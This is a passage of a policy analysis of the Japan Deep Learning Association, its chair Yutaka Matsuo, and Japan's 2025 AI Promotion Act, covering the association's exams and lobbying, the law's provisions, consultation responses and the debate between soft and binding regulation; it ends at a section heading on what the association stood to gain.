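# The Japan Deep Learning Association and Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025

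## The association, its chair and the 2025 law

The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) is a non-profit industry and training body in Tokyo. Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and nearly all of today's prominent AI systems use it. JDLA sets exams in the subject, publishes guidance for companies that use AI and submits policy proposals to public bodies. Its chair is Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo.

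In May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) to promote the research, development and use of AI. The law carries no penalties. Matsuo, who heads an association that promotes AI, also chaired both of the government advisory bodies whose joint report led to the bill.

### An association built around exams

A group of deep-learning start-ups founded the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) on 1 June 2017, after arguing for about a year over what such a body should do, and announced it that November. JDLA's *AIがもたらす社会と人材育成について* (2018), a slide deck for a meeting with a government minister, gives their reasons. Japan had lost on the internet, and they did not want it to lose on deep learning too. They also thought "AI" had become a word that anyone could use to mean anything, so bad work would drive out good unless somebody certified the people who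 knew the technology. This is why JDLA holds exams, which Matsuo's message on JDLA's page calls the association's first and most important activity.

JDLA runs two main exams. The generalist exam (G検定) is for people who want to apply deep learning in a business, and anyone may take it. The engineer exam (E資格) is for people who build the systems, and candidates must first complete a course that JDLA has certified. Colleges and private companies sell these courses at prices they set, using a syllabus that JDLA writes. JDLA (2018) justified the course requirement by arguing that training a network takes time and involves chance, so a short written test cannot show whether an engineer is competent.

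The first generalist exam, in December 2017, drew 1,448 people. By July 2024 the total had reached 121,123, of whom 80,087 had passed, and the engineer exam had drawn another 10,915 candidates. Ryutaro Okada, JDLA's executive director, gave these figures in a 2024 talk, *AI時代に求められる人材育成*.

The same talk allows a rough estimate of JDLA's exam income. The yearly totals imply that 23,359 people sat the generalist exam in 2023 and 2,177 the engineer exam. At the full fees that Okada lists, ¥13,200 and ¥33,000, they would have paid about ¥380 million in total. At the student rates, they would have paid about ¥176 million. The real sum probably lies between the two, less any discounts, and excludes whatever members pay. This estimate is based on public prices and headcounts rather than accounts, but it suggests that exams are a significant source of income for the association. TAC's *更新版 G検定の試験概要*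 (2026), a notice from an exam school, gives the same ¥13,200 generalist fee for 2026, with six online sittings and three in exam halls.

Membership has grown along with the exams. In December 2018, JDLA had 19 regular corporate members, 15 supporting companies and 12 individual experts. By July 2024, Okada counted 46 regular members, 49 supporters and 25 public bodies, mostly prefectures and cities. According to JDLA's *Association Member*, regular members are companies with deep learning at the core of their business, while supporters need only agree with what the association does. Supporters are divided into platinum, gold and silver classes. Some supporters have a direct interest in the exams. GMO Media (2023), for example, announced in the same notice that it had joined as a supporter and that it would launch a preparation course for the generalist exam.

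Thirteen directors serve alongside Matsuo. Five are academics and one is a lawyer. Others come from the chip maker NVIDIA, the Japanese arm of OpenAI, the software company Fujisoft and the AI company ABEJA. The directors include Ryutaro Okada, who runs JDLA from day to day and co-founded ABEJA in 2012, and Yosuke Okada, ABEJA's chief executive.

### Guidance and policy work

JDLA has offered the government advice from early on. One of its five listed activities is "advising society", which it explains as providing information to the administrative and legislative sides of public organisations. In 2018 one of its committees commented on the economy ministry's guidelines for contracts on AI and data. JDLA (2018) also describes a public policy committee under Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher and JDLA director. That committee briefed members on topics such as the effect of a copyright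 reform on deep learning and the rules on profiling in the EU's data protection law.

Much of this work later moved into study groups. The board picks the themes, and a board member chairs each group. JDLA's *What is a Study Group?* gives "timely and concrete policy proposals" as one of their aims, and lists groups on contracts, on personal data and, under Ema, on who should control and evaluate AI systems. JDLA (2023), a guide to the groups, adds that a chair may invite people from the relevant ministries as observers. The association therefore had a regular setting where companies, academics and officials could discuss AI rules well before the government began work on a statute. None of these documents shows what officials learned from the groups.

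JDLA's most widely used product outside the exams is probably its template of rules for staff use of generative AI, which any organisation can copy and adapt. JDLA published the template on 1 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and revised it that October, according to JDLA notices that Hatena Bookmark reproduces. *生成AIガイドラインに新解釈を加える* (2025), from JUAS, an association of corporate computer users, reports that many companies draw on the template, and names Chiba Prefecture and Sophia University among the bodies that cite it.

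### Yutaka Matsuo

Matsuo earned an undergraduate degree in electronic and information engineering at the University of Tokyo in 1997 and a doctorate there in 2002. He then worked at a national research institute and was a visiting researcher at Stanford before returning to Tokyo as an associate professor in 2007. He has been a full professor since 2019. His 2021 slides, *ディープラーニングの今*, give this career history and also list him as chair of the JDLA and an outside director of the investment group SoftBank.

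His government role grew quickly in 2023. The AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts chaired by Matsuo, first met on 11 May, with Prime Minister Fumio Kishida present.

### From study group to statute

The Council sat below the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, in which the Chief Cabinet Secretary presides over all the ministers. In July 2024 the government set up the AI Institutional Study Group under the Council to advise on whether and how to legislate, and made Matsuo chair of the group as well. The two bodies Matsuo chaired could only recommend policy, which the ministers had the power to decide.

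The study group met seven times and heard from fifteen researchers, companies and others, according to the official summary by the Council and the study group. A draft report appeared on 26 December 2024. After a public consultation, the Council and the study group adopted the final text, formally an interim report, on 4 February 2025. They called for a stronger command centre for AI policy, a national strategy, a government guideline in line with international principles, and official inquiries followed by advice to companies. For most specific risks, they preferred to rely on Japan's existing laws.

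*グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers, gives the dates of the remaining steps. The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025 and sent it to the Diet, which passed it on 28 May. The Act was promulgated on 4 June, and most of it took effect that day. The chapters on the national plan and the new headquarters took effect on 1 September, bringing the Act fully into force.

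The law includes the report's main proposals for a command centre (Articles 19 to 28), a strategy (Article 18), a guideline (Article 13), and inquiries and advice (Article 16). This shows that the two bodies' advice had considerable influence on the law, but not whose ideas prevailed within them.

### What the Act does

Hard law consists of binding statutory rules that the state can enforce, while soft law consists of guidelines and codes that organisations are asked but not compelled to follow. Until 2025, Japan's AI-specific rules were soft law. The main example is the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first issued in April 2024. Companies were using version 1.1, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025), when the Diet passed the Act, and version 1.2 followed in March 2026.

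The Act is a statute, but the "hard" label fits it poorly because most of its 28 articles give tasks to the government. Japanese lawyers call this type of statute a basic law, which sets principles and duties and leaves the detail to plans and guidelines. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, a one-page government summary, gives two reasons for the Act, that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many citizens are worried about AI. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, places detailed duties on companies that supply or use AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations.

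Article 7 is the important provision for companies. It covers anyone who develops or provides AI products, and any business that uses them. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), the government's English version, says businesses are "to endeavor" to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, but "must cooperate" with measures that national and local government carry out under the Act. It is unusual for a law to ask companies to use more AI, but the duty to cooperate matters more because officials can cite it when they question companies. Article 7 also applies to foreign companies that do business with people in Japan, as the responsible minister told the Diet in April 2025, although the Act has no clause on this.

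Article 13 requires the government to write a guideline on the proper development and use of AI, in keeping with international norms. In practice those norms include the Hiroshima Process, a 2023 G7 initiative that produced voluntary principles for advanced AI. The government adopted the guideline on 19 December 2025. According to One Asia Lawyers' summary, it sets no fixed standard and leaves each organisation to judge what its own uses require. Companies are expected, but not legally required, to involve senior management in overseeing AI, explain within reason where training data came from, work on ways to mark AI-generated content, prepare for breakdowns, and keep talking to the people whose data they use.

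Articles 14 and 15 are the closest to JDLA's work. Article 14 requires the government to help train and secure people with AI expertise, in cooperation with local government, research institutes and business, and Article 15 requires it to promote public education about AI. Neither mentions exams or any particular training body. More public effort on AI skills could well widen the market for JDLA's certificates, but that is an inference. Matsuo had already linked the exams to public policy in 2023, when he presented them as a route to better pay in a paper for a government council on economic policy.

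Article 16 is the provision closest to supervision. The government is to follow trends in AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and then give guidance and advice to those concerned "or take other necessary measures". One Asia Lawyers point out that the Japanese text says the government *takes* such measures, which is stronger than saying it *may* take them. However, a committee of the Diet's lower house attached a non-binding resolution urging officials to protect trade secrets and avoid placing heavy burdens on companies when making inquiries.

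The Act's last two chapters provide for an AI Basic Plan and a headquarters to draft it. The headquarters consists of all the cabinet ministers, with the prime minister as chair, and the cabinet approves the plan. The first plan dates from 23 December 2025 and the second from 14 July 2026. A new body, the AI Strategy Expert Panel, has provided expert advice since September 2025, again with Matsuo as chair.

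### What "no penalties" means in practice

In a hypothetical case, a recruitment company starts screening job applicants with an AI tool and ignores the government's guideline. Its managers do not oversee the tool, and the company has no plan for failures. The tool exposes applicants' personal data, and one applicant suffers real loss as a result.

Ignoring the guideline is not an offence. Once the harm comes to light, officials can use Article 16 to gather and analyse information on the case, and can remind the company that Article 7 obliges it to cooperate. If it refuses, it breaches a statutory duty but faces no sanction. Officials can still issue guidance and advice. They might also name the company publicly, which the press has reported the government is considering for some cases. The Act does not explicitly grant this power, so officials would have to rely on the general wording of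 Article 16. Publicity could hurt a recruiter that depends on its reputation more than a modest fine would, but it might hardly matter to a company that nobody has heard of.

The Act gives officials no power to fine the company or order the tool out of service, and it gives the applicant no right to compensation. Any such penalty or remedy has to come from other laws. The leak falls under the law on personal information. The applicant can sue for damages under ordinary civil law. In April 2026 the economy ministry published a guide to applying civil law in AI cases, which distinguishes tools that assist a human decision from tools that people rely on in place of one. Prosecutors would need an offence under the Penal Code or another statute. If the tool had harmed the applicant in a way that no existing law covers, the state could respond only with advice and publicity.

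A supplementary provision of the Act requires the government to review how the law is working in light of international trends and social change, and to take whatever measures it finds necessary. The provision sets no date for the review. The lower-house committee went further in its resolution and asked the government to consider regulation in proportion to risk if new dangers emerge that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle.

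## The case for promotion first, and what the association said

In the interim report of February 2025, the Council and the study group gave their reasons for a light law, beginning with Japan's low use of AI. Citing a 2024 white paper from the communications ministry, they reported that 9.1% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56.3% in China, 46.3% in the United States and 34.6% in Germany. Among companies, 46.8% used it in their work, compared with more than 84% in both the United States and China. The government put AI investment in Japan in 2023 at about $0.7 billion, 12th in the world. The Council and the study group warned that if use stayed this low, Japan could become less competitive.

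These figures are a good reason to encourage AI, but they do not show that regulation should be light. Japan fell behind while it had no AI-specific statute, so strict AI law cannot have caused the gap. The interim report also includes a survey of 620 people who were unsure about generative AI or did not want to use it. When asked what would change their minds, they most often chose systems to monitor and audit its use, ways to tell true information from false, and rules on privacy and data leaks, each at about 22%. More rules might therefore lead some of these people to use it. The case for promotion first also has to show that existing laws already cover most harms, that technology changes faster than statutes can, and that strict early rules would set Japan back permanently.

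### Existing laws, speed and caution

To support the first claim, the Council and the study group drew up a table of 14 risks and found laws that apply to 13. For example, product liability and road vehicle law cover malfunctioning self-driving cars, and labour law covers unfair hiring decisions. They also cited real cases. One person put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, which fell under defamation and copyright law, and another used generative AI to write a computer virus, which the Penal Code already forbids. The only risk for which they listed no law was that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

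The table offers limited reassurance, because an entry means only that some law is relevant, and doesn't show that the law would prevent the harm or compensate anyone for it. In the published results of the consultation, the electronics industry association JEITA pointed out that the draft had two blanks. The second concerned harmful relationships between people and AI, such as when someone becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI and dies by suicide. Officials added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention at the suggestion of a member of the public, but that law is about public prevention policy and has no rules for chatbots.

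The argument about speed is stronger. A rule that restricts people's rights has to define clearly what it covers, which takes time. Ministries can revise guidelines much faster, and they revised the AI Guidelines for Business three times in the first two years. But guidelines depend on companies to cooperate, and the Council and the study group accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce.

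Computing thresholds are an example of how a fixed rule can go wrong. The EU places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, on the assumption that bigger models are riskier. The Council and the study group noted that developers were already building powerful models without relying on scale, and they left open what a better test would be.

Last, the Council and the study group described Japanese companies as generally very law-abiding, and feared that a new regulation would make them hold back from research and new services more than the law required. They argued that the damage to competitiveness could be lasting in such a fast-moving field. They cited no study for this. JEITA, which had reason to welcome the argument, objected that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, so the habits of Japanese companies should not be the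 starting point.

The Council and the study group concluded from this that, as a general rule, the government should respect companies' own efforts and regulate by statute only where those efforts cannot be expected to work. They still saw a use for a statute. Official inquiries need companies' cooperation, so they wanted a legal basis for them, and they thought legal duties could influence companies even without penalties.

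### The testimony of two AI companies

Two companies that build deep learning systems had presented much of this case to the study group at a hearing on 10 September 2024. The official minutes, AI制度研究会 (2024), summarise what they said and how members responded.

Naohiro Furukawa, a lawyer at ABEJA, argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system without knowing what it is for. The same language model might draft advertisements in one company and help assess patients in another. He therefore wanted rules for particular uses, based on existing laws and soft law, and saw no need to regulate generative or general-purpose AI as a technology. In his view, people think Japan has no AI regulation only because the government has not explained how existing laws apply. He asked for guidance on this, training in how to assess risks, and published examples of companies doing so.

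A member asked whether developers of general-purpose AI should at least disclose how they test for safety, including by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Furukawa replied that people learn little from most disclosure of this kind, because there was no agreed test or dataset for comparing companies' results. The expertise was also concentrated in large companies such as OpenAI, and smaller ones could not match it. This is a serious objection to a disclosure duty in 2024, but it is also an argument for developing common tests. Furukawa said he would welcome standards that small companies could meet.

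Shuhei Fujimura of Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that also applies AI to industrial machinery, went further and questioned whether Japan had the kind of documented problem that would justify a new law. He argued that the market would eliminate bad AI, because developers want to protect their reputations and business customers avoid unethical products, and that the state should legislate only where this failed. He rejected the idea of starting strict and relaxing the rules later because, he said, AI was moving too fast and a country that fell behind once would never catch up.

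Fujimura also doubted that Japan could enforce rules on the most advanced models. He saw national security as a main purpose of such rules, and did not expect foreign companies to give Japan security information even if Japanese law required it. He asked the government to encourage the use of Japanese language models instead, for instance through its purchasing rules. He also said heavy disclosure and reporting duties would cost start-ups too much.

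When a member asked what existing law failed to cover, Fujimura could not think of a particular example. He said the state should regulate harmful acts whether or not they involved AI. His market argument works best for companies like his own, which have a reputation to protect and customers who can leave. Market pressure does little to deter a fraudster with no reputation to lose, or to protect a job applicant who never chose the tool that rejected them. One member accepted that reputation matters but said important areas would sometimes need hard law and enforcement of existing statutes. Another suggested that regulation could protect companies as well as constrain them.

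Both companies also had an obvious interest in lighter duties. They could still be right, and their practical knowledge of testing and costs was a good reason to invite them. But the claim that lost ground can never be regained was a prediction, and the company that made it would have had to bear the cost of the rules.

Neither witness spoke for JDLA. ABEJA has close ties to JDLA through two JDLA directors, Ryutaro Okada and Yosuke Okada. The minutes show no link between JDLA and Preferred Networks. They list Ryutaro Okada among the study group members at the hearing, but don't identify which member asked each question or made each comment.

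### What Matsuo said as chair

Matsuo's clearest statement on regulation before the bill came on 26 December 2024, when he presented the draft interim report to Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba. According to the minutes, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), he said Japan should make use of its existing laws and guidelines and avoid excessive regulation that would hinder innovation, while taking the measures that were indispensable. He listed five:

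1. The government should buy and use AI responsibly, because others would follow its example.
2. Existing industry and safety laws should deal with medical devices, self-driving cars and important infrastructure, with changes where the spread of AI makes them necessary.
3. The state should write a guideline based on the Hiroshima Process and urge companies to follow it. It should also investigate malicious cases and keep track of what the main AI companies are doing.
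4. Japan should develop technology that reduces risk, such as ways to trace where a piece of content came from, and its AI Safety Institute should work on better methods for making AI safe.
5. The government needed a stronger command centre for AI policy.

He was summarising a draft that two committees had discussed, so the list may differ from what he would have written alone. He added his own view that Japan had so far made the best possible moves in AI policy as quickly as possible. He also asked the government to prepare a bill promptly, so he was not arguing for guidelines alone.

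At the end of the meeting, Matsuo returned to the choice between hard and soft law. He said he had been impressed when members of the study group told him earlier that day that the plan went beyond this division. The plan used soft law where suitable, but it also gave the government some power to investigate and called for companies to provide information about how they kept their AI transparent and sound. Matsuo described this as a very finely worked-out form of hard law. That description is generous, because the scheme had no penalties, but it shows that he saw the statute as part of the answer.

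Matsuo spoke again at the Council meeting on 2 June 2025, five days after the Act passed. According to the minutes, he repeated what he had told the lower house, that Japan has a lot of room to grow because it has been slow to digitise and to use AI. The interim report had treated the same lag as a danger. Matsuo mentioned better medical care, less paperwork in government and more capable robots. He also wanted universities and technical colleges to train more people, and start-ups to help Japan build more of its own AI and close its deficit in digital trade.

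A member unnamed in the minutes gave the strongest defence at that meeting of a law without penalties. This member argued that officials are often reluctant to use severe powers when a case is unclear, and that without penalties, officials and companies could both raise problems early and look into them without fear. Matsuo included the point in his summary of the discussion, though not necessarily as his own view. In his own remarks, he supported promotion and warned against too much regulation, but he did not reject binding rules in principle anywhere in these minutes.

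### What JDLA itself put on record

JDLA's most relevant statement came before the study group existed. Between 20 January and 19 February 2024, two ministries consulted the public on the draft AI Guidelines for Business, and JDLA was one of 47 organisations that responded. In their summary of the responses, the ministries grouped similar comments and listed everyone who had made them, so it is hard to tell who wrote what. However, two comments are attributed only to JDLA.

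In the first, JDLA complained that the draft asked for more precautions against risk than organisations could carry out, and that some were too vague to act on. It gave the example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. JDLA argued that this depends largely on how well the user understands AI, so a company can only partly prevent it. It wanted the ministries to replace "necessary measures" with measures that were realistic and in proportion to the risk, such as a warning.

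The second comment was about systems that face conditions their developers did not expect. The draft suggested fail-safe designs, among other methods. JDLA said these would be very hard for small companies to build and asked the ministries to add simpler options, namely displaying a warning or shutting the system down. The ministries noted both comments but did not promise to change the text.

JDLA had more success with a comment listed under its name and that of Chowa Giken, another respondent. The draft asked developers to document their work as far as possible so that others could check it later. The comment warned that Japanese AI companies would have to spend time and money on this while their foreign competitors could spend theirs on development. It asked for records to be chosen according to risk and kept in any form that people could check afterwards. The ministries partly met this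 request by adding a note that documentation did not need a particular format.

The most revealing comment, listed under JDLA, Google, JEITA and others, argued that Japanese companies tend to treat even guidelines as something they must obey, while foreign companies feel no such duty. Strict guidelines could therefore slow Japanese companies without affecting their foreign rivals. JDLA probably wrote this comment. It opens with almost the same words as the comment on documentation and the same first phrase as JDLA's own comment on automation bias, and JDLA is the only organisation listed under all three.

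If the argument is right, it weakens the case for soft law. The interim report favoured guidelines partly because they restrict innovation less. But if Japanese companies obey guidelines as though they were law and foreign companies ignore them, guidelines will cause the over-caution that the Council and the study group feared from statutes, but only among Japanese companies. A binding rule that the state enforced against everyone would at least treat competitors alike. The comment did not draw that conclusion, and instead asked for guidelines that let each company do what it considered necessary once it had identified the risks.

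JDLA, whose members expected to follow the guidelines, wanted more than a shorter text. It and Chowa Giken also asked for clearer instructions on which logs developers should keep, and JDLA joined several other organisations in asking Japan to bring its categories of AI companies into line with international ones.

The evidence is thinner on the choice between hard and soft law. The ministries listed JDLA among 11 organisations under the heading of support for soft law. One comment under that heading, which any of the 11 could have written, urged the government to remain cautious about hard law in future because it could discourage innovation. The 11 included the national association of consumer advisers, which told the government a year later that uniform rules for domestic and foreign AI companies would reassure consumers. An organisation could evidently welcome these guidelines and still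 want firmer rules elsewhere.

JDLA's template for staff use of generative AI fits the same approach, since it helps each organisation set its own rules. But a company might also want such a template under a strict law, so the template is weak evidence of what JDLA thought about legislation.

When the government consulted on the draft interim report from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, JDLA was not among the 38 organisations listed as responding. It may have seen no need, because its executive director, Ryutaro Okada, was already in the study group. Okada attended the meeting on 26 December at which Matsuo asked members to approve the draft for consultation, and nobody objected, according to the minutes. The minutes do not name the members who spoke, so any remarks by Okada cannot be identified. None of these official records contains a statement in JDLA's name on the bill or the Act.

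The claim that JDLA backed promotion over binding regulation is therefore only partly documented. In early 2024 the association supported non-binding guidelines and asked the ministries to make them less demanding, especially for small companies. This suggests that it preferred a law without penalties to one like the EU's. But there is no comparable evidence that it opposed binding rules in general or campaigned for the Act, and neither Matsuo's speeches as government chair nor ABEJA's testimony establishes the association's position.

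## The case for binding rules, and events since the Act

Guidelines only affect companies that are willing to follow them. The 2024 complaint by JDLA and others about foreign companies that ignore guidelines can therefore be used to argue for binding rules. The telecoms company SoftBank used it that way a year later in its response to the draft interim report. According to the published consultation results, SoftBank warned that some foreign companies would weigh the risk of penalties against the profit, move into grey areas and drive Japanese AI companies out of the market. It asked for the same regulation at home and abroad.

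Long supply chains make the problem worse. In a University of Tokyo working paper called *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*, Ogawa (2024) reports interviews with 13 Japanese companies that make or supply AI. Five said that so many businesses now contribute data, components and software to an AI system that it is hard to tell who is responsible for what. A company can bind its own customer by contract, but not someone further down the chain who misuses its product. Ogawa argues that a clear statute could bind everyone in the chain, which would also reduce the risk for careful companies.

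Supporters of binding rules also say the harm has already begun. In the consultation, individuals described fake pornographic images of real people, threats against artists, and AI systems that imitate the work of people who never agreed to its use. A company that profits from a tool and pays nothing for such harm has little financial reason to prevent it.

### What people asked for in the consultation

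The government received 4,557 comments on the draft interim report, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. Nearly a quarter of the individuals' comments concerned the part of the draft on applying existing laws and using soft law. According to the officials' summary, individuals considered existing laws and guidelines inadequate and wanted regulation with penalties. They also asked for a duty to disclose training data, watermarks to identify AI-generated images, and a place for rights holders among the experts and witnesses.

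Organisations mostly asked for restraint. They wanted clear definitions, rules that matched those of other countries, and inquiries that did not expose trade secrets or take up too much staff time. Amazon said officials should request only information that a specific risk made necessary. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, argued that penalties could discourage research and that duties without penalties would be enough.

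But some organisations wanted more regulation. The newspaper publishers' association asked for a duty to disclose training data. The recording industry association wanted developers to keep records of the works they used, and a procedure for rights holders to obtain those records. NAFCA, an anime and film association, wanted compulsory watermarks. The division was therefore more between those who build or sell AI and those whose work it is trained on than between organisations and individuals.

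Officials made two additions to the draft in response to the calls for penalties. They wrote that the government would consider a guideline asking developers to reduce improper outputs, share information about their systems and risks, and be suitably open about training data. They also added examples of existing laws already being used against misuse. In a smaller edit, they extended the entry on AI in hiring and dismissal to cover treatment during employment. They merely noted most of the other comments.

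The totals do not measure public opinion, because the respondents chose themselves. An illustrator who fears losing work to AI has more reason to write to the government than an office worker who finds it handy for email. Individuals also sent more than two comments each on average, and officials counted respondents as individuals unless they could identify them as organisations. The comments are more useful for finding harms and gaps in the draft, since one person can notice a gap that everyone else has missed.

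### What the surveys add

In its summary of the bill, the government cited a 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG. In Japan, 77% of respondents said AI needed regulation, compared with 67% in the United States, 65% in Germany and 56% in China. Only 13% of respondents there thought current rules made AI safe to use, compared with 30% in the United States and 74% in China. The government used these figures to argue for its bill, but they support a stricter law at least as well.

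KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a later study with the University of Melbourne, covered 47 countries. In Japan, 23% considered the rules and safeguards adequate and 50% did not, placing Japan joint last with Finland and New Zealand. The 23% combines answers to four questions, so the apparent rise from 13% may not be real. People in Japan were unusually doubtful about the rules but not about AI itself, since 41% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, close to the overall figure of 42%.

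The government wants more people to use AI, and across the study, people who thought the rules adequate were more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67) and to use it (0.45). That fits the argument that distrust slows adoption but does not prove it, because people who use AI every day may worry less about regulation. A strict statute might not win people over quickly. Finland scored as low as Japan after the EU had adopted its AI Act, although most of the Act did not yet apply. Of all respondents, 83% knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country, so many were probably expressing a general feeling rather than judging particular rules.

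People who want regulation do not necessarily want penalties. In Ogawa's survey of 1,000 people in Japan, about 55% leaned towards firm oversight by government or industry bodies, and only 12% towards leaving decisions to companies. Ogawa then asked about specific requirements, such as disclosing the use of AI or explaining errors, for systems used in cancer diagnosis, hiring, lending and criminal sentencing. For most requirements, between 20% and 30% wanted a law with sanctions, while about 40% wanted the state to set guidelines for companies to follow.

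The second answer is popular but ambiguous. When Ogawa asked why regulation was necessary, about 40% said companies would not comply without it. Guidelines without sanctions can do little about such companies, so some respondents may have had something stronger than Japan's guidelines in mind. The survey also excluded people who had never heard of AI. NEC, an electronics company that develops AI, helped fund the research.

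In the early 2023 interviews, companies were more favourable to hard law than the industry was in its public statements. Seven of the 13 companies supported regulation in proportion to risk. Four wanted rules on how companies manage safety, and four wanted certification by an independent body. Six worried that strong legal regulation could hold back innovation, but three thought rules could also push companies to innovate. Each figure counts only the companies that raised the point, so the others did not necessarily disagree.

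Ogawa contrasts this with the consultation on the AI Guidelines for Business, where JDLA and others backed soft law. One explanation is that the guidelines also cover the accuracy of AI systems, which companies prefer not to see fixed in law. Another is that the interviewees spoke anonymously and for themselves, whereas a company that publicly admits a need for some regulation may get more than it wanted. If the second explanation is right, public support for soft law is a poor guide to what companies, possibly including JDLA's members, would privately accept.

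### Doubts among the experts and in the upper house

Some of the government's own advisers wanted firmer action. In the AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 minutes of 26 December 2024, an unnamed member described deepfake investment scams on social media, fake online shops and phishing attacks driven by AI. The member said the technology was developing much faster than the law and called for strict legal regulation of consumer fraud.

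Another member was concerned about hiring. American companies had begun to use AI to select applicants, and the practice was spreading to Japan despite criticism that the results could be unscientific and discriminatory. The member singled out software that supposedly reads emotions from faces, which the EU prohibits in workplaces and schools in most cases. Japan had helped create the OECD's AI principles, under which people harmed by an AI decision should get an explanation and a chance to challenge it, but the member doubted that Japanese employers followed this principle. The member first asked ministries to check whether companies were obeying existing law and to enforce it, with new laws or guidelines where they found gaps.

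Other members praised the draft, and one called it the best approach for the time being. Neither critic opposed publishing it, so their disagreement was about what the government should do next.

On 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed, the upper house's Cabinet Committee adopted a non-binding resolution of its own, with 20 requests to the government. The committee asked the government to enforce the law strictly against deepfake pornography, especially when it involves children, to make more requests to websites to remove it, and to reduce the burden on victims who file criminal complaints. It also asked the government to consider new legislation, if necessary, to protect intellectual property and people's rights over the commercial use of their name and likeness.

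The committee's most important request about the Act itself was for the government to work out effective measures for dealing with foreign companies and any business that does not follow official guidance or advice, and to act on the results. This request addresses the Act's main weakness, its lack of sanctions. But the committee, like its lower-house counterpart, also told officials not to burden companies too heavily.

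### How far existing law reaches

Much of the disagreement depends on whether existing law and voluntary guidance cover the harms in question, which varies by harm. Using a deepfake to commit fraud is already a crime, and a fraudster is as likely to ignore an AI statute as an AI guideline, so new penalties for fraudsters would add little. Binding duties might help more if they applied to the companies that supply the tools or carry the fraudulent advertisements, because officials can find and fine those companies.

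In hiring, the harm may go unnoticed. Labour law may forbid a discriminatory tool, but rejected applicants often do not know that an employer used one. In one of Ogawa's group interviews, a 25-year-old man feared that people who fell below a certain standard would fail at every company they applied to. Inspections under existing law could uncover some of these cases. But employers have little reason to disclose that they use such a tool, so giving applicants a right to know would probably require a binding rule.

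Existing law offers creators even less. One company-side commenter on the guideline pointed out that copyright law has exceptions that cover AI training. Better enforcement would not help an artist who objects to something the law allows. If a developer does break the law, the artist may never find out, because developers need not disclose their training data.

### The guideline of December 2025

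Under the Act, the government addressed labels and training data through its guideline. It held two one-week consultations, receiving 352 comments on the outline in November 2025 and 377 on the full draft in December. Individuals sent about 300 of the comments each time. Individuals and businesses complained that a week was too short. One commenter warned that the deadline could skew the results, because individuals with strong views could answer at once while companies needed internal clearance. Officials replied that they planned to finish the guideline by the end of the year.

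Many commenters wanted compulsory labels on AI-generated content. One described how a town's official account had recently warned residents about a bear because of an AI-generated picture. Another said fakes had spread after the earthquake off Aomori on 8 December, and that one had more than 20,000 views on TikTok. The draft asked companies to build in, "as needed", technology for identifying AI content. Officials kept that approach, saying companies' own efforts should come first. They added records of a file's origin as an example of such technology.

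A binding rule could require the companies that make popular AI tools to label their output, and many hoaxers probably use those tools. It would not stop a determined deceiver, who could remove the label or choose a tool that does not add one. Voluntary labelling depends on each company deciding that labels are worth adding.

The argument over training data was harder to settle. One commenter doubted that the guideline would work because some AI companies, mainly foreign ones, already ignored the government's published views on AI and copyright. On the other side, a commenter said no Japanese law or international agreement appeared to require openness about training data. Another warned that only wealthy companies could afford to build large models if developers had to ask every rights holder for permission. This is a strong objection to requiring permission but a weaker one to requiring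 disclosure, which would cost less, though it could expose trade secrets.

Officials tried to satisfy both sides by rewriting the footnotes. Under the new wording, companies should meet requests for information about training data as far as possible, and should consider and discuss them sincerely even when trade secrets are involved. Rights holders can cite the footnotes in negotiations but cannot use them to compel an answer.

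Voluntary rules can also be a burden for companies that want to comply. One commenter on the outline argued that innovation slowed because each company had to work out for itself how much AI governance was enough. The commenter asked for a law with minimum duties and penalties.

Another commenter asked the government to commit to enforcing existing laws more strongly against both Japanese and foreign companies. Officials replied that existing law would remain the basis for dealing with AI risks. They said that for new risks and malicious cases, they would establish the facts and then act with the relevant ministries where necessary.

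In the second AI Basic Plan, of July 2026, the government promises to keep the system under review. The upper-house committee had asked for constant review, and both committees wanted the government to consider regulation if existing laws and guidelines failed. But neither the committees nor the Act defined failure. The government could, for example, track how many AI companies answer requests about training data, or how many follow official advice. Without such a test, each side can interpret the same incident as support for its own view.

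## Matsuo's two roles and the association's influence

Matsuo still chairs the meetings of the experts who now advise the government on AI policy, and he has also chaired JDLA since 2017. Whether these roles conflict depends on how a conflict of interest is defined. In its guidelines for the public service, the OECD (2003) says that one exists when an official has private interests that "could improperly influence the performance of their official duties". The OECD calls this an actual conflict even if the interest has not changed anything the official did. If it has, the OECD would call that misconduct or abuse of office.

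In an apparent conflict, private interests appear able to sway the official but in fact could not. In a potential conflict, the official has an interest that does not affect their present duties but would affect duties they might take on later. For example, an official who owns shares in a bus company has a potential conflict while working on school meals. It becomes an actual conflict if they are asked to choose a bus contractor.

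The interest can be a post in an association, even an unpaid one, if the post could reasonably be considered likely to influence the official improperly. The guidelines are recommendations to governments and mainly concern people who work in the national administration, so a professor who chairs an advisory council is at the edge of their scope. But they cover advice as well as decisions, so they are a fair standard for judging Matsuo's position.

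### What JDLA and its members stood to gain

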